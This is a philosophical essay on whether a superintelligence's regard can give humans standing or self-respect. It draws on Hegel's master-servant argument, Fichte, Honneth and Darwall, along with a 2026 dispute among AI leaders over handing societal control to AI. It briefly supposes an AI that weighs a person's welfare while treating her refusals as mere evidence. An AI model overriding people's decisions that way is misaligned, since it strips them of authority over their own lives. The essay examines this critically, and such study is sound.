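# Recognition from a superior being: can a superintelligence's regard give humans standing or self-respect?

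## What do recognition, standing and self-respect mean here?

Recognition theory is a branch of social and political philosophy. Its central claim is that people become secure in their own worth largely through other people's acknowledgment. Most recognition theorists follow the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) in holding that this acknowledgment must be mutual. Nearly all of this work is about relations between humans. It is much less clear what follows if the acknowledgment comes from a far superior being, such as a superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task).

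Suppose such a system exists and is benevolent and, in whatever way it can be, sincere. Ruth, a retired bus driver, has spent six years writing a history of the canal that runs through her town. She shows the system her manuscript, and it tells her that the book is good. Some weeks later, when she is low, it tells her that she matters. She probably feels better. She has probably also learned something about her book, since a reader that capable is unlikely to be badly wrong about a canal history. But most people would say that she mattered before the system told her so, and its kind words don't give her any rights.

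### Recognition and identification

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* distinguishes three everyday senses of "recognize": grasping a fact (recognizing that one has made a mistake), identifying someone (recognizing a friend in the street) and acknowledging someone's status, achievements or rights. Philosophers of recognition use the word in the last sense. A door with a face scanner can identify Ruth without recognizing her in this sense. Identifying her as an autonomous agent requires no favorable attitude, but recognizing her as one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, means valuing her for it and often brings an obligation to treat her in a certain way. So recognition is both taking someone to have a certain worth or authority and treating them accordingly. The system has not recognized Ruth if it tells her that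 she matters but disregards her whenever she is in the way.

Many theorists add conditions on who can do the recognizing. The philosopher Heikki Ikäheimo's definition requires that the recognized person take the recognizer as a relevant judge, which we can call the authority condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a willful criminal, whose high opinion of us we may not count as recognition because we give his judgment no weight. A superintelligence seems to meet the condition easily as a judge of canal histories, but it is less obvious that intelligence makes anyone a relevant judge of whether Ruth matters.

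The reciprocity condition is more demanding. Under it, recognition succeeds only if the recognizer also treats the recognized as someone whose judgment counts. Readers usually draw this condition from Hegel's story of a master and a servant, but not everyone accepts it as part of the concept of recognition. The philosopher Arto Laitinen distinguishes a narrow sense of recognition, which requires mutuality, from a wide sense, which requires only adequate regard for something valuable. In the wide sense, we can recognize an animal or even a landscape, and neither has to notice. The system would then recognize Ruth as soon as it gave her due weight, even if she never heard about it, whereas the narrow sense would also require mutuality between them.

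### What "standing" covers

People use "standing" for at least three different things, and "you matter" could be about any of them.

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and so can be wronged. Someone who leaves a newborn out in the cold wrongs the child, even if the law allows it and the neighbors approve.

Social standing is a position with rights and powers that exists because others accept it. Citizenship is an example. Ruth can vote because officials, courts and other voters treat her as entitled to vote. If they all stopped, she could no longer vote, though she would have reason to complain.

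Second-personal authority, a term from the American philosopher Stephen Darwall, is the standing to make demands of another and hold them to account. If a man pushes in front of Ruth in a queue, she can tell him to go back, and he then owes *her* either compliance or an answer. This obligation to her is different from his recognising that queue-jumping makes the world slightly worse. Darwall argues that anyone who resents or blames a person already assumes that person can hold themselves and others to shared commitments. On his view, this shared authority grounds the equal dignity of persons.

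It is common to have some of the three without the rest. Most people think a dog has moral status, but a dog can't demand anything of anyone in Darwall's sense. A company can own property and sue, but few people think it matters for its own sake. An enslaved person has the same moral status as anyone else but, where the law permits slavery, almost no social standing. In Ruth's case, the system might weigh her welfare very carefully while treating her "no" as just more evidence about what would make her happy. It would then acknowledge her moral status but deny her second-personal authority, and it could do this without ever being unkind to her.

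Philosophers also disagree about whether recognition acknowledges a worth that already exists (the response model) or creates the status it ascribes (the generation model). Citizenship seems to fit the generation model, and a newborn's moral status the response model.

### Love, rights and esteem

The most influential account of the forms of recognition comes from the German philosopher Axel Honneth, whose *The Struggle for Recognition* appeared in 1992. *A Vital Human Need* (Ikäheimo 2009) explains that Honneth divides recognition into love, respect and esteem, each of which is supposed to support a matching attitude toward oneself. Love, from parents, partners and friends, supports self-confidence, a basic trust in oneself and one's needs. Respect, which in modern societies mostly takes the form of equal legal rights, supports self-respect. Esteem, which society gives for accomplishments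 and contributions, supports self-esteem. In this account, someone who never experiences one of these attitudes from others will find it very hard to hold the corresponding attitude toward herself, and without it she lacks psychological resources she needs to make anything of her life.

The system expressed esteem in what it said about the canal book. "You matter" is harder to classify because it could express love or respect, and the two can conflict. Ikäheimo describes love as caring about someone's good life for its own sake, and respect, at its most basic, as taking someone to be a co-authority over the norms you share. Loving parents constantly overrule a two-year-old. A superintelligence could likewise love Ruth well without taking her to be a co-authority over anything.

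Darwall's 1977 article "Two Kinds of Respect" draws a related distinction. It reconciles the moralists' claim that we owe everyone equal respect with our habit of respecting some people more than others, which we don't consider a mistake. Darwall argues that the word "respect" refers to two attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) defines recognition respect as a disposition to give some fact about a thing its proper weight in deciding what to do, and to let that fact constrain one's conduct. When the fact is simply that someone is a person, everyone gets the same respect. Appraisal respect is thinking highly of someone. It comes in degrees, and people earn it by merit and can lose it.

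Darwall limits appraisal respect to the moral quality of character and conduct, or to traits that bear on this. The system shows Ruth appraisal respect if it admires her for six years of honesty with difficult archives, but admiring her prose is ordinary esteem. Recognition respect is narrower than what Honneth calls "recognition", which also includes love and esteem.

The distinction is standard, but it has critics. Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, proposes replacing it with a contrast between hierarchical and egalitarian respect, and argues that the hierarchical notion is the fundamental one. He traces the egalitarian notion mainly to the Enlightenment, and to Immanuel Kant in particular. This history is awkward for Ruth's case, because respect in a hierarchy is mostly shown to superiors, as by a child to a parent or a courtroom to a judge. The American philosopher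 Joel Feinberg described one form of respect as an uneasy watchfulness toward dangerous or powerful things, such as a new sailor might have for the sea. A superintelligence would presumably have nothing to fear from Ruth, so if it respects her at all, it has to be because she has a rightful claim on its conduct. Feinberg lists this as a separate form of respect, and Kant thought we owe it to every person.

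### Self-respect and self-esteem

Self-respect here means a secure sense of being someone whose claims count, and self-esteem means a favorable view of one's own qualities and achievements, though in ordinary talk the two words are nearly synonyms. A person can be pleased with herself for telling good jokes or winning a competition without thinking this makes her a good person, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on respect takes from Darwall.

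Ruth might be proud of her book and still be servile, apologizing for taking up her doctor's time and assuming that her brother-in-law's plans come before hers. She would then have self-esteem without much self-respect. Or she might come to think the book is poor and still calmly insist that the publisher keep to the contract, in which case she would have self-respect without much self-esteem. So praise for the manuscript bears most directly on her self-esteem, and we would need a further argument to show that it helps her self-respect at all.

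(Philosophers also speak of evaluative self-respect, the confidence that one's character and conduct come up to standard. It is easy to mistake for self-esteem, but it answers to standards that the person has reason to accept, whereas self-esteem can rest on anything she happens to prize, successful thuggery included.)

### Why theorists call recognition a need

In his 1992 essay "The Politics of Recognition", the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor called due recognition "a vital human need", which became the theory's best-known slogan. He argues that we form our identity, meaning our understanding of who we are, in dialogue with the people who are important to us, and that we keep doing so all our lives. If those around us show us a demeaning picture of ourselves, we may come to accept it. Taylor's examples include colonized peoples whose conquerors portrayed them as inferior and uncivilized,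 and he describes the result as a crippling self-hatred.

The psychological claim about recognition is that people who go without it have trouble valuing themselves and their projects. The moral claim is that we owe people recognition and wrong them by withholding it. Neither claim follows from the other. Someone who makes a contemptuous remark to Ruth wrongs her even if she is too secure to be hurt by it. An honest bad review may destroy her confidence, though the reviewer did nothing wrong.

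Ikäheimo thinks Honneth put too much weight on the psychological side of recognition. Honneth hoped to show that people are driven to fight for recognition by injuries to how they relate to themselves. But such injuries often leave people paralyzed or acting aimlessly, and people also fight over harms unrelated to how they feel about themselves. This seems right, and it means that a superior's regard could make Ruth feel much better without helping to answer the moral question. Taylor's cases are evidence that contempt from the powerful does damage, but it doesn't follow that approval from the powerful does as much good.

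Ikäheimo's 2022 book *Recognition and the Human Life-Form* contrasts Taylor, for whom recognition shapes who someone is, with Hegel and his predecessor J. G. Fichte, for whom it helps make us persons at all. If Fichte and Hegel are right, other people's recognition helped make Ruth a person decades ago, so the system's regard comes too late to do that for her. (A child who grew up talking mostly to such a system would be a different case.) For an adult, the open question is mainly the one Taylor's view raises, whether the system's regard can change how she understands herself and whether it should.

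### What "superior" can mean

A recognizer can be superior to us in intelligence, in power, or in needing nothing from us, and it can have any one of these without the others. A prisoner can be more intelligent than every guard and still be unable to leave. A dull dictator can ruin any physicist in the country, but he needs soldiers and tax collectors to keep that power. A self-sufficient hermit may need nothing from the nearby town, but he has no power over it. A superintelligence might start out like the prisoner, more intelligent than everyone but dependent on people for electricity, chips and permission to run, and only later become superior in all three ways.

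The kind of superiority matters. The system's intelligence gives Ruth a reason to trust its verdict on her book. Its power determines how much its regard can do for her, and perhaps whether she feels free to disagree with it.

Need is the easiest of these to overlook. Human superiors have nearly always wanted something from the people below them, such as labor or taxes, which has given those people some power over their superiors. A superintelligence might remove that power. In *Handing over humanity*, an essay about attitudes among AI developers in San Francisco, Teslo (2026) reports that people there treat the permanent displacement of human labor almost as a given and have almost no satisfying answer to how humans might remain useful to one another. If they are right, many people would have only a superior's good opinion to rely on.

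Ruth's system is benevolent because the example stipulates it. A real system could be superior in every sense above without being good or caring about her at all.

### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over a version of this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios on November 25 that a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, proponents argue that once AI has proved better than any human at curing disease or heading off disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control for themselves. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far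 less once statistics show that the cars are safer. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wants people to have agency over the future.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will, and said that he opposes AI governing society but often favors AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Williams (2026) replied on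 December 5, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

Whatever Amodei thinks, some people hold the view openly. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Others only expect this to happen. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society, and urged them to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this consensus because they think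 the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

The quarrel is about control, but recognition comes up repeatedly. Mills recalls that in a 2024 essay Amodei suggested one possible future economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps on a basis derived from human values. In Honneth's terms, humans would receive esteem from a superior, along with an income. Mills also reports that Elon Musk recently repeated his old view that after superintelligence humans will be "like pet Labradors". A well-kept Labrador has moral status, and its owner loves it and may often praise it sincerely, but it has no standing to call the owner to account. So far, nothing the system has said to Ruth gives her that standing either.

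## What does Hegel's argument about master and servant show?

Hegel adapted the idea that recognition has to be mutual from J. G. Fichte. About a decade earlier, Fichte had argued that people can't become aware of their own freedom without someone else's help.

### Fichte's summons

Fichte, in *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796), asks how anyone comes to think of herself as free, meaning able to set goals and carry them out. A girl can think of herself as acting only if she is already aware of something to act on, such as a stone in her way. But she can see the stone as an obstacle only if she already thinks of herself as trying to do something. The explanation seems circular, because she needs each thought before she can have the other.

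Fichte's solution is an encounter that gives her both thoughts at once. He calls it a summons, a call from outside to act freely. To use an example that isn't Fichte's, suppose her father holds out a red cup and a blue cup and asks which one she wants. The question comes from outside her, as the stone does, but to understand it, she must understand that the answer is up to her. Whether she takes the blue cup or walks away, Fichte thinks she has used her freedom.

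Fichte argues that the only purpose of a summons is to make someone understand it, so whoever issues it must have the concepts of reason and freedom and must be a free being too. He concludes that a human being becomes human only among other humans, and that the everyday name for the summons is upbringing. This raises the question of who brought up the first human couple. Fichte answers that it must have been a rational being that was not human, and he points to "an old, venerable document", evidently the Book of Genesis. So although he insists that recognition is mutual, he has a superior being start it, and that being cares for humans only until they can bring each other up.

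Fichte's argument for mutuality starts from the father's restraint. The father could have pushed a cup into the girl's hand. By asking, he limits himself and leaves her some room to act, because he thinks she may be free, though he can't yet know it. She confirms it by her conduct, in particular by limiting herself in turn and leaving room for him. If she never does, he loses his grounds for treating her as free. Fichte concludes: "One cannot recognize the other if both do not mutually recognize each other." Neither can see what the other is thinking, so privately believing the other is free is not enough.

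Clarke (2009), in *Fichte and Hegel on Recognition*, argues that this isn't a theory of respect in any moral sense. Fichte wanted a legal order that would hold together even if everybody were selfish. In such an order, each person leaves the others their share of freedom because they might otherwise invade hers, and if that doesn't restrain her, the state may use force. Clarke classes this as a merely prudential kind of what Darwall calls recognition respect, since she gives other people's freedom some weight only because it would be unwise not to. Prudence supports mutual recognition only while each side can hurt the other, so someone with nothing to fear from her neighbors has no prudential reason to keep it up. According to Clarke, Hegel's early *System of Ethical Life* (1802–3) contains the reply to Fichte that even legal recognition has to involve a moral attitude.

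### From the need for recognition to the master's victory

Hegel's best-known treatment is in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). The book goes through a long series of outlooks, and Hegel tries to show that each one fails by its own standards, a method that philosophers call immanent critique. The master and servant appear fairly early, in paragraphs 178 to 196 of the usual English numbering. (Hegel's word *Knecht* means a servant or footman, as *The roots of Hegel's "master-slave relationship"* (2007) points out, though many commentators write "slave".)

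Hegel begins by claiming that a self-conscious being exists as self-conscious only if another self-conscious being acknowledges it. Before he tells the story of the master and servant, he describes successful recognition, in which each party does what it demands of the other, and does it only insofar as the other does the same. One party acting alone would achieve nothing. When recognition succeeds, both parties "recognize themselves as mutually recognizing one another".

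When the two first meet, they do not yet recognize each other as self-conscious beings. Each is sure of itself but sees the other as an object, one living thing among others. Its certainty of itself is therefore, in Hegel's phrase, "still without truth". Each may be convinced that it is free and more than a clever animal, but nothing outside its own mind has confirmed this yet.

He tries to prove it by showing that he isn't tied to staying alive. He risks his life and tries to kill the other, who does the same. Robert Brandom makes some sense of this strange step in *The Allegory of Mastery*. Brandom argues that when someone is willing to die for a commitment, she makes it part of who she is, and her biological life becomes something she could give up. That explains the risk. He explains the fight by what each party wants, which is for everything to be whatever he takes it to be. That includes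 the other party, so he can't have what he wants until the other submits, whereas a predator that wins a fight over a carcass can simply eat it.

In *Hegel and the Master-Servant Dialectic*, an annotated edition of the relevant texts, Blunden (2007) finds the story scarcely plausible if it is about individuals. He reads the two figures as self-contained communities that meet with no shared culture to mediate between them, and war and conquest between such communities are sadly familiar. Hegel later wrote that the fight for recognition can occur only in a state of nature, because people in civil society and the state already have that recognition. So he did not think that modern citizens must risk their lives to be sure of themselves.

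If one fighter kills the other, he remains unrecognized, because a corpse can't recognize anyone. The fight can produce recognition only if both live, which happens when one of them finds that he values his life more than his claim to recognition and gives in. He becomes the servant and the winner becomes the master.

In Hegel's argument, the master wants an independent being to confirm his independence, but by winning he makes the only candidate, the servant, dependent on him. The servant works on things and the master only has to enjoy them. The servant also accepts the master's view of who matters, and treats his own needs as unimportant. For "recognition proper", the master would also have to do to himself what he does to the servant, and the servant would have to do to the master what he does to himself. But the master never treats his own will as the one that should give way, and the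 servant never makes a demand on the master, so the recognition is "one-sided and unequal".

### How the servant changes

The servant fares better than the master. In the fight he feared for his whole existence, not just part of it, and that fear shook everything he had taken as fixed. Hegel thinks this terror gives him a first, inward sense of himself as distinct from his particular wants and attachments. He then practices that detachment every day, because serving the master requires him to set his own wants aside.

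Hegel gives the largest role to work. The master uses up what the servant makes, so his satisfaction doesn't last. The servant has to hold back his own desire and shape something that lasts. When he looks at a table he has made, he sees his own idea out in the world and discovers that he has a "mind of his own". Hegel insists that the servant also needs the fear of death. That fear stays mute and inward without work, but work without it produces only stubbornness, or a cleverness that gives the servant command of a few things and leaves him otherwise unchanged.

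Nobody recognizes the servant at any point in Hegel's argument. The master thinks no better of him than before, and the servant gets his new sense of himself from the table. Ruth may have got something similar from six years' work on the canal before anyone had read a page. The servant's case is awkward for Hegel's opening claim that a self-conscious being exists only through another's acknowledgment. But Hegel doesn't present the servant's independence as complete. The next outlook in the book is Stoicism, in which a person can be free in thought while still in chains.

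Hegel also used the idea that fear and forced labor educate people to argue that colonial slavery could be justified for a time, and a group of Hegelians in St. Louis used it in a qualified defense of American slavery. People do get a sense of their own powers from making things, as Hegel observed, but there is little reason to think they have to be forced to work or fear for their lives first.

### The argument about the master

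Commentators disagree about what the master's failure is supposed to prove. Saunders (2025), in *What's Wrong with the Master?*, a critical paper for the Aristotelian Society, notes that some take Hegel to be refuting domination, while others think his target is the pursuit of absolute independence, or solipsism. Saunders works mainly from the accounts of two Hegel scholars, Stephen Houlgate and Robert Stern. Their version of the argument goes roughly like this:

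1. The master wants to be wholly independent, and he wants someone else's recognition to confirm that he is a free being.
2. *Dependence:* he relies on the servant, both for being a master at all and for the things he consumes.
3. *Worth of the recognition:* another's recognition can confirm his freedom only if he regards the other as independent and gives the other's judgment some weight.
4. He regards the servant as dependent and gives the servant's judgment no weight.
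5. *Conclusion:* mastery gives him neither the independence nor the recognition that he wanted, so it fails on its own terms.

Hegel's argument about dependence is separate from his argument about recognition. A master could depend on his servants for every meal and still get all the recognition he wants, or he could be self-sufficient and get none. The second argument matters more for recognition theory, and it combines the authority condition with the reciprocity condition. The master has no reason to take the servant's judgment seriously because he has refused to treat the servant as someone whose judgment counts. Fear makes this worse, and Blunden compares the master to a torturer who realizes that his victim has only told him what he wanted to hear.

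One condition can be met without the other, though. A Roman who wrote poems might trust his educated Greek slave's opinion of them completely and still give the slave no say in anything. The Roman would learn something about his poems, but he would not get what Hegel's master wants, which is acknowledgment as a free being from someone entitled to refuse it.

Cunniff, writing in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, thinks the standard readings, which stress either recognition or dependence, have no basis in Hegel's text. On his reading, Hegel builds on Aristotle's idea of the slave as a living tool. The master makes complete control over this tool his highest goal and so, like King Midas, ends up giving absolute value to something he regards as a mere means. This may well be part of what Hegel had in mind, but paragraph 191 is explicitly about what "recognition proper" requires, so it is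 hard to believe that the quality of the recognition plays no part in the master's failure.

### Why the servant's recognition disappoints

Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, did more than anyone to make the passage famous. Arthur (1983) describes how Kojève's quasi-Marxist reading put it at the center of the whole *Phenomenology*. In *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, Kojève starts from the idea that animals want things like food, while humans also want other people's desire, in the sense that they want others to value them. This is how people can come to want objects with no biological use, such as a medal or an enemy's flag.

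In Kojève's reading, the master fought because he wanted another human being to value him, but he sees the slave as an animal or a thing, so the slave's recognition can't satisfy him. Kojève calls this an "existential impasse". More victories won't help, because each one only produces another slave, and the master can't give up mastery, because he has staked his life on it. The slave has no such attachment to his position. He already recognizes the master's freedom, so for mutual recognition he only has to make the master recognize his freedom in return. Kojève concludes that the future belongs to the slave, and that history is the history of the slave's work.

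Kojève says that recognition satisfies the master only if it comes from someone he considers worthy to give it. He also says that only mutual recognition satisfies people fully. *History and Desire in Kojève* (Boucher, 1998) reports his view as a demand for recognition "as an equal by an equal", which he thought possible only in a universal state. But a worthy recognizer need not be an equal. A great violinist's praise can satisfy a student because the two are not equals. The Hegel scholar Frederick Neuhouser, whom Saunders cites, points out that even reciprocal recognition need not be equal. The master's dissatisfaction with the servant's recognition is therefore good evidence that people want recognition from someone they respect, but much weaker evidence that only an equal will do.

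(Boucher has a different complaint. He thinks Kojève treats the confrontation with death as something an individual goes through before any social life, although for Hegel people become self-conscious only through one another.)

Brandom argues that the master confuses power with authority. The master thinks that he has all the authority and the servant has all the responsibility. On Brandom's reading of Hegel, anyone's authority comes partly from other people's recognition, so a master who denies that anyone else's view counts has power but no authority.

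In *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), Brandom compares the master to someone who wants to be a celebrity and comes to despise the crowd whose admiration makes him one. Such a person can see himself only in "a mirror of morons", which makes self-respect difficult. The master also owes his position to people he holds in contempt, so Brandom thinks he has a low opinion of himself.

The last step of the comparison goes too far. A singer who thinks her fans have no taste can still think well of her singing, if she trusts her own ear or her teacher's, but she can't consistently prize her fame. In the same way, the master can go on thinking that he is brave and clever. His contempt for the servant undercuts only his pride in being a master, insofar as being a master means having an authority that others accept.

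### Is the master really dependent?

Saunders agrees that nobody can be a master without a servant, but he doubts that this matters much. Every relationship involves dependence in this thin sense. If someone throws litter into your garden whenever he walks past, he depends on you, since he needs your garden to do it, but telling him so would be a feeble reply.

Houlgate and Stern answer that the master also relies on the servant's labor for the things he uses. Saunders accepts that this is more substantial, but says the master might be able to do the work himself and just prefer not to, in which case he could survive without a servant. Saunders's more damaging point is that the master could be content to depend on the servant in both ways. Most people who buy bread depend on bakers and don't regard this as a defeat. Dependence is a defeat only for a master who wanted to need nobody, and few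 real masters can have wanted that.

### What if the master only wants work?

Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer from Martinique, wrote in a footnote to *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952) that the master he describes differs from Hegel's. Fanon's master laughs at the slave's consciousness, and "What he wants from the slave is not recognition but work." If Fanon is right, it hardly matters what the slave's recognition is worth, because the master never wanted it.

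The American philosopher Allen Wood put the objection in general terms in 1990. Dominating others gives a master more means and removes obstacles to what he wants, so it increases his freedom in the ordinary sense. If someone prefers this freedom to the kind Hegel has in mind, Hegel's argument gives him no reason to respect anybody's rights.

A defender of Hegel can reply that the passage, which comes long before the book reaches ethical life, is only meant to show that one primitive outlook fails. Saunders thinks this is partly true, but it means that the argument doesn't apply to most actual masters. Wood suggests a bolder reply, that a man who wants to dominate others has an inadequate conception of himself as a human being. Saunders asks what "inadequate" means. If it means that the master is a poor specimen of a human being, he can answer that he is an excellent specimen of a bully,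 and ask why he should prefer to be human in the approved sense. If it means that he isn't what he *ought* to be, then the objection is moral and doesn't depend on whether he defeats himself.

Neither reply really answers Fanon's point. A Hegelian can say at most that some masters want more than work. A slaveholder who insists on gratitude as well as labor wants a kind of recognition, so Hegel's argument applies to him.

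### Masters among themselves

Even a master who badly wants recognition may not need it from the servant. Wood imagines a privileged race, caste or class whose members recognize one another as persons and treat everyone else as nonpersons. They get their confirmation from each other and have much to gain by ignoring outsiders. Saunders makes the same point about Brandom's celebrity, who could find another celebrity and join them in scorning the masses. Wood adds that people are very good at finding or inventing differences to justify excluding others, and that some of Hegel's own remarks about women and African peoples can be used this way.

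Hegel's defenders can rightly say that such masters aren't *absolute* masters, because they have equals as well as slaves. But this reply again restricts the argument to someone who wants to be above everyone.

The philosopher Jonny Thakkar gives a better reply in "Basic Equality" (2024). He concedes that a master with a good circle of peers may have all the esteem and security he needs, and may feel no danger in the slave's presence. But on Thakkar's reading, Hegel claims that the master lacks authority in relation to the slave. Without mutual recognition, the master can't *know* himself as an authority over the slave, because he can't *be* one. His friends' admiration, however sincere, doesn't help, because the missing recognition is between him and the slave.

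Thakkar says the real question is whether this is true and why it should matter. He thinks that to answer it, a Hegelian has to find at least one kind of authority that requires reciprocal recognition and show that we have reason to value it. Not every kind of authority requires such recognition. Parents have authority over a baby who can't recognize them as authorities, and a doctor's authority about a fever rests on what she knows.

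Promises are a better candidate. Suppose a slaveholder offers a slave his freedom after ten more years of work, and asks him to give his word that he won't run away. If the slaveholder is sincere, he must think the slave can bind himself by a promise and could rightly complain if the freedom never came. To that extent he already treats the slave as someone who can make claims on him. If he thinks the slave can't make any claims, it is hard to see how he could accept the man's word. He could still predict what the slave will do or lock the gate, but he couldn't hold the slave to a promise while denying him the right to do the same in return. Darwall's second-personal authority has much the same structure, since each side has to see the other as able to hold people to account.

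Thakkar values relations like this because they let people make claims on one another that they couldn't otherwise make. The master may not care about this, and if a locked gate gives him everything he wants, he won't notice that anything is missing. But he still lacks such a relation, and a Hegelian can say so without claiming anything about how he feels.

### Wrong, whether or not it fails

Saunders's main objection is that this emphasizes the wrong thing. Slavery wronged enslaved people, and it would have been just as wrong if every master had been satisfied. He compares the argument from self-defeat to telling slaveholders that slavery isn't the most profitable system available. That might persuade some of them, but it would suggest that profit is what matters. Following Kant, he argues that domination is wrong because it fails to respect others as rational agents.

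This would look dogmatic to Hegel, who held that one bare assertion is worth as much as another, but Saunders doesn't mind. He says that if he is sure of anything, it is that dominating others or having slaves is wrong, and that moral explanations come to an end at some point. He allows that the master misses something good. The tyrant in Plato's *Republic* never has a true friend and is always somebody's master or somebody's slave, and most people would hate to live like that. But a tyrant who doesn't want friends, or who finds them among other tyrants, hasn't failed by his own standards.

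Saunders is surely right about why slavery is wrong, but this doesn't affect the premise about the worth of the servant's recognition. It can be wrong to dominate someone and also futile to look to him for confirmation of one's freedom.

### What survives

Hegel's argument holds up as a conditional. If a person wants another person's free acknowledgment, he can't get it by force or while treating the other's judgment as worthless, even if he has plenty of admirers elsewhere. If Thakkar is right, there is also a kind of authority that nobody can have over another person without recognizing that person in return, whether or not he wants it.

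Hegel's master fails because he despises the only person who recognizes him. This doesn't prove that mastery always defeats itself. It also doesn't establish the lesson many readers take from the passage, that only equals can give each other recognition worth having, because people can respect a judge who is far above them.

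## Does the argument still apply when the superior gives the recognition?

Hegel's master gets recognition from a man he has beaten and whose opinion he ignores, whereas Ruth gets hers from a system that judges books far better than she does. If recognition goes wrong because the person receiving it looks down on the one giving it, nothing has gone wrong in Ruth's case. So Hegel's argument doesn't show that all recognition between unequals is worthless, or that a superintelligence's must be.

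She isn't quite in the servant's position either, because the master thinks nothing of the servant. Hegel never describes a master who sees that the table his servant has made is beautiful and tells him so. To find out whether the argument applies to Ruth, we have to separate Hegel's reasons for finding the servant's recognition of the master inadequate and see which still apply when the superior gives the recognition.

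### Authority, sincerity and reciprocity

Two of those reasons are that the servant's recognition meets neither the authority condition nor the reciprocity condition. The servant is also afraid, which suggests a sincerity condition under which the recognizer must give recognition freely and because of what the recognized person is like.

David Hume gives a classic argument for something like the authority condition in *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observes that approval satisfies us much more when it comes from people we esteem than from people we despise, and that contempt hurts most when we value the judgment of the person showing it. If we had a simple instinct for fame, he argues, anybody's praise would satisfy us. A fool and a wise man both give us another person's judgment, but the fool's has less influence on our own.

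Hume thinks that other people's opinions of us affect us through authority and sympathy. By authority he means that we treat someone's judgment as a kind of argument for what they affirm. In sympathy, we notice the signs of a feeling in someone's face or talk and form an idea of it. We are always vividly aware of ourselves, and this vividness spreads to whatever is closely related to us, until the idea becomes the feeling itself. Sympathy therefore works best between people who resemble each other and live close together. Hume's evidence includes men of good family who lose their money and move away to do menial work among strangers, because contempt is hardest to bear from relatives who live nearby.

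A superintelligence would have plenty of authority in Hume's sense, but perhaps not much sympathy would pass between it and Ruth. Its verdict might convince her that the canal book is good and still please her less than a nod from a man she used to drive buses with. (Hume adds that a wise man's approval pleases us more after a long and intimate acquaintance, so this might change with time.)

All this is about what pleases people, and pleasure is an imperfect guide to whether recognition has succeeded. Hume mentions plagiarists who enjoy praise they know they don't deserve. He also says that popular fame can please a man who despises the crowd, because the number of admirers makes their opinion matter more to him. A master with ten thousand servants might therefore enjoy their admiration more than Hegel's argument would suggest. But the plagiarist has to daydream to enjoy his praise, and most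 people can tell the difference between enjoying praise that way and being admired for something they did.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a king who threatens to punish any subject who doesn't acknowledge his superiority. He gets no meaningful recognition, because his subjects don't choose to give it. The entry takes this as a sign that recognition probably has to be mutual. It seems to me better evidence only that recognition has to be sincere. Shakespeare's King Lear takes his daughters' declarations of love so seriously that he divides his kingdom according to them, but the two elder daughters' declarations are still worthless, because they make them to get the land.

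Praise is sincere only if the recognizer would have said something else about a worse book. If a system tells every author that their book is good, Ruth learns nothing about hers from its praise. "You matter" is different because it is presumably true of everybody, so the system could sincerely say it to eight billion people. But it would have to say it because of something about them, rather than just to cheer them up.

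The table applies the three conditions to Hegel's case, to a friendship between equals and to Ruth's case.

| Who recognizes whom | Authority | Sincerity | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servant recognizes master | Fails: the master gives the servant's judgment no weight | Fails: the servant is afraid | Fails: the servant defers to the master, who ignores him in return |
| Equal recognizes equal | Usually met, though an equal can be a poor judge | Often met, though equals also flatter | Usually met |
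| Superintelligence recognizes human | Met for canal histories, less clearly for whether someone matters | Possible: it has nothing to fear from her, though its makers may have built it to please | Open: she takes its judgment seriously, but it may not take hers seriously |

A superintelligence meets the first two conditions fairly well. It may even be more sincere than most human superiors, who usually want something from the people they praise. Most of the disagreement is therefore about reciprocity.

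### Which side is holding back?

In Hegel's story, the master receives recognition but refuses to count the judgment of the person giving it. Ruth's case is different because the doubt is about the one giving the recognition. This difference matters because the usual argument for reciprocity places a requirement on the one receiving it.

Laitinen (2010), in *On the Scope of 'Recognition'*, calls that argument the mutuality insight. Your view of me can count as recognizing me only if I recognize you as a recognizer. The master fails this condition because he doesn't recognize the person whose regard he receives. Ruth meets it as soon as she takes the system to be a judge worth listening to. If the system also thinks well of her, there is recognition in both directions, and nothing in the argument so far requires the system to care what she thinks about anything.

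Anyone who finds the system's regard defective therefore needs a further reason why the *recognizer* should give weight to the judgment of the person it recognizes. What counts as a good reason depends on what "reciprocity" means, and philosophers have used the word in at least three senses.

### Recognition in different roles

On the least demanding reading, recognition is reciprocal if each party recognizes the other in some role, even if the roles differ. This is the natural way to take Neuhouser's remark that reciprocal recognition need not be equal. Stern (2021), in *Is Hegelian recognition second-personal?*, gives the example of an officer commanding a soldier. The officer has to recognize the soldier to some degree, or he would only be coercing him. But the soldier accepts that the officer has authority over him in matters where he has none over the officer. Stern also cites Hegel's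 remark that citizens in a modern state get their honor from their post or trade.

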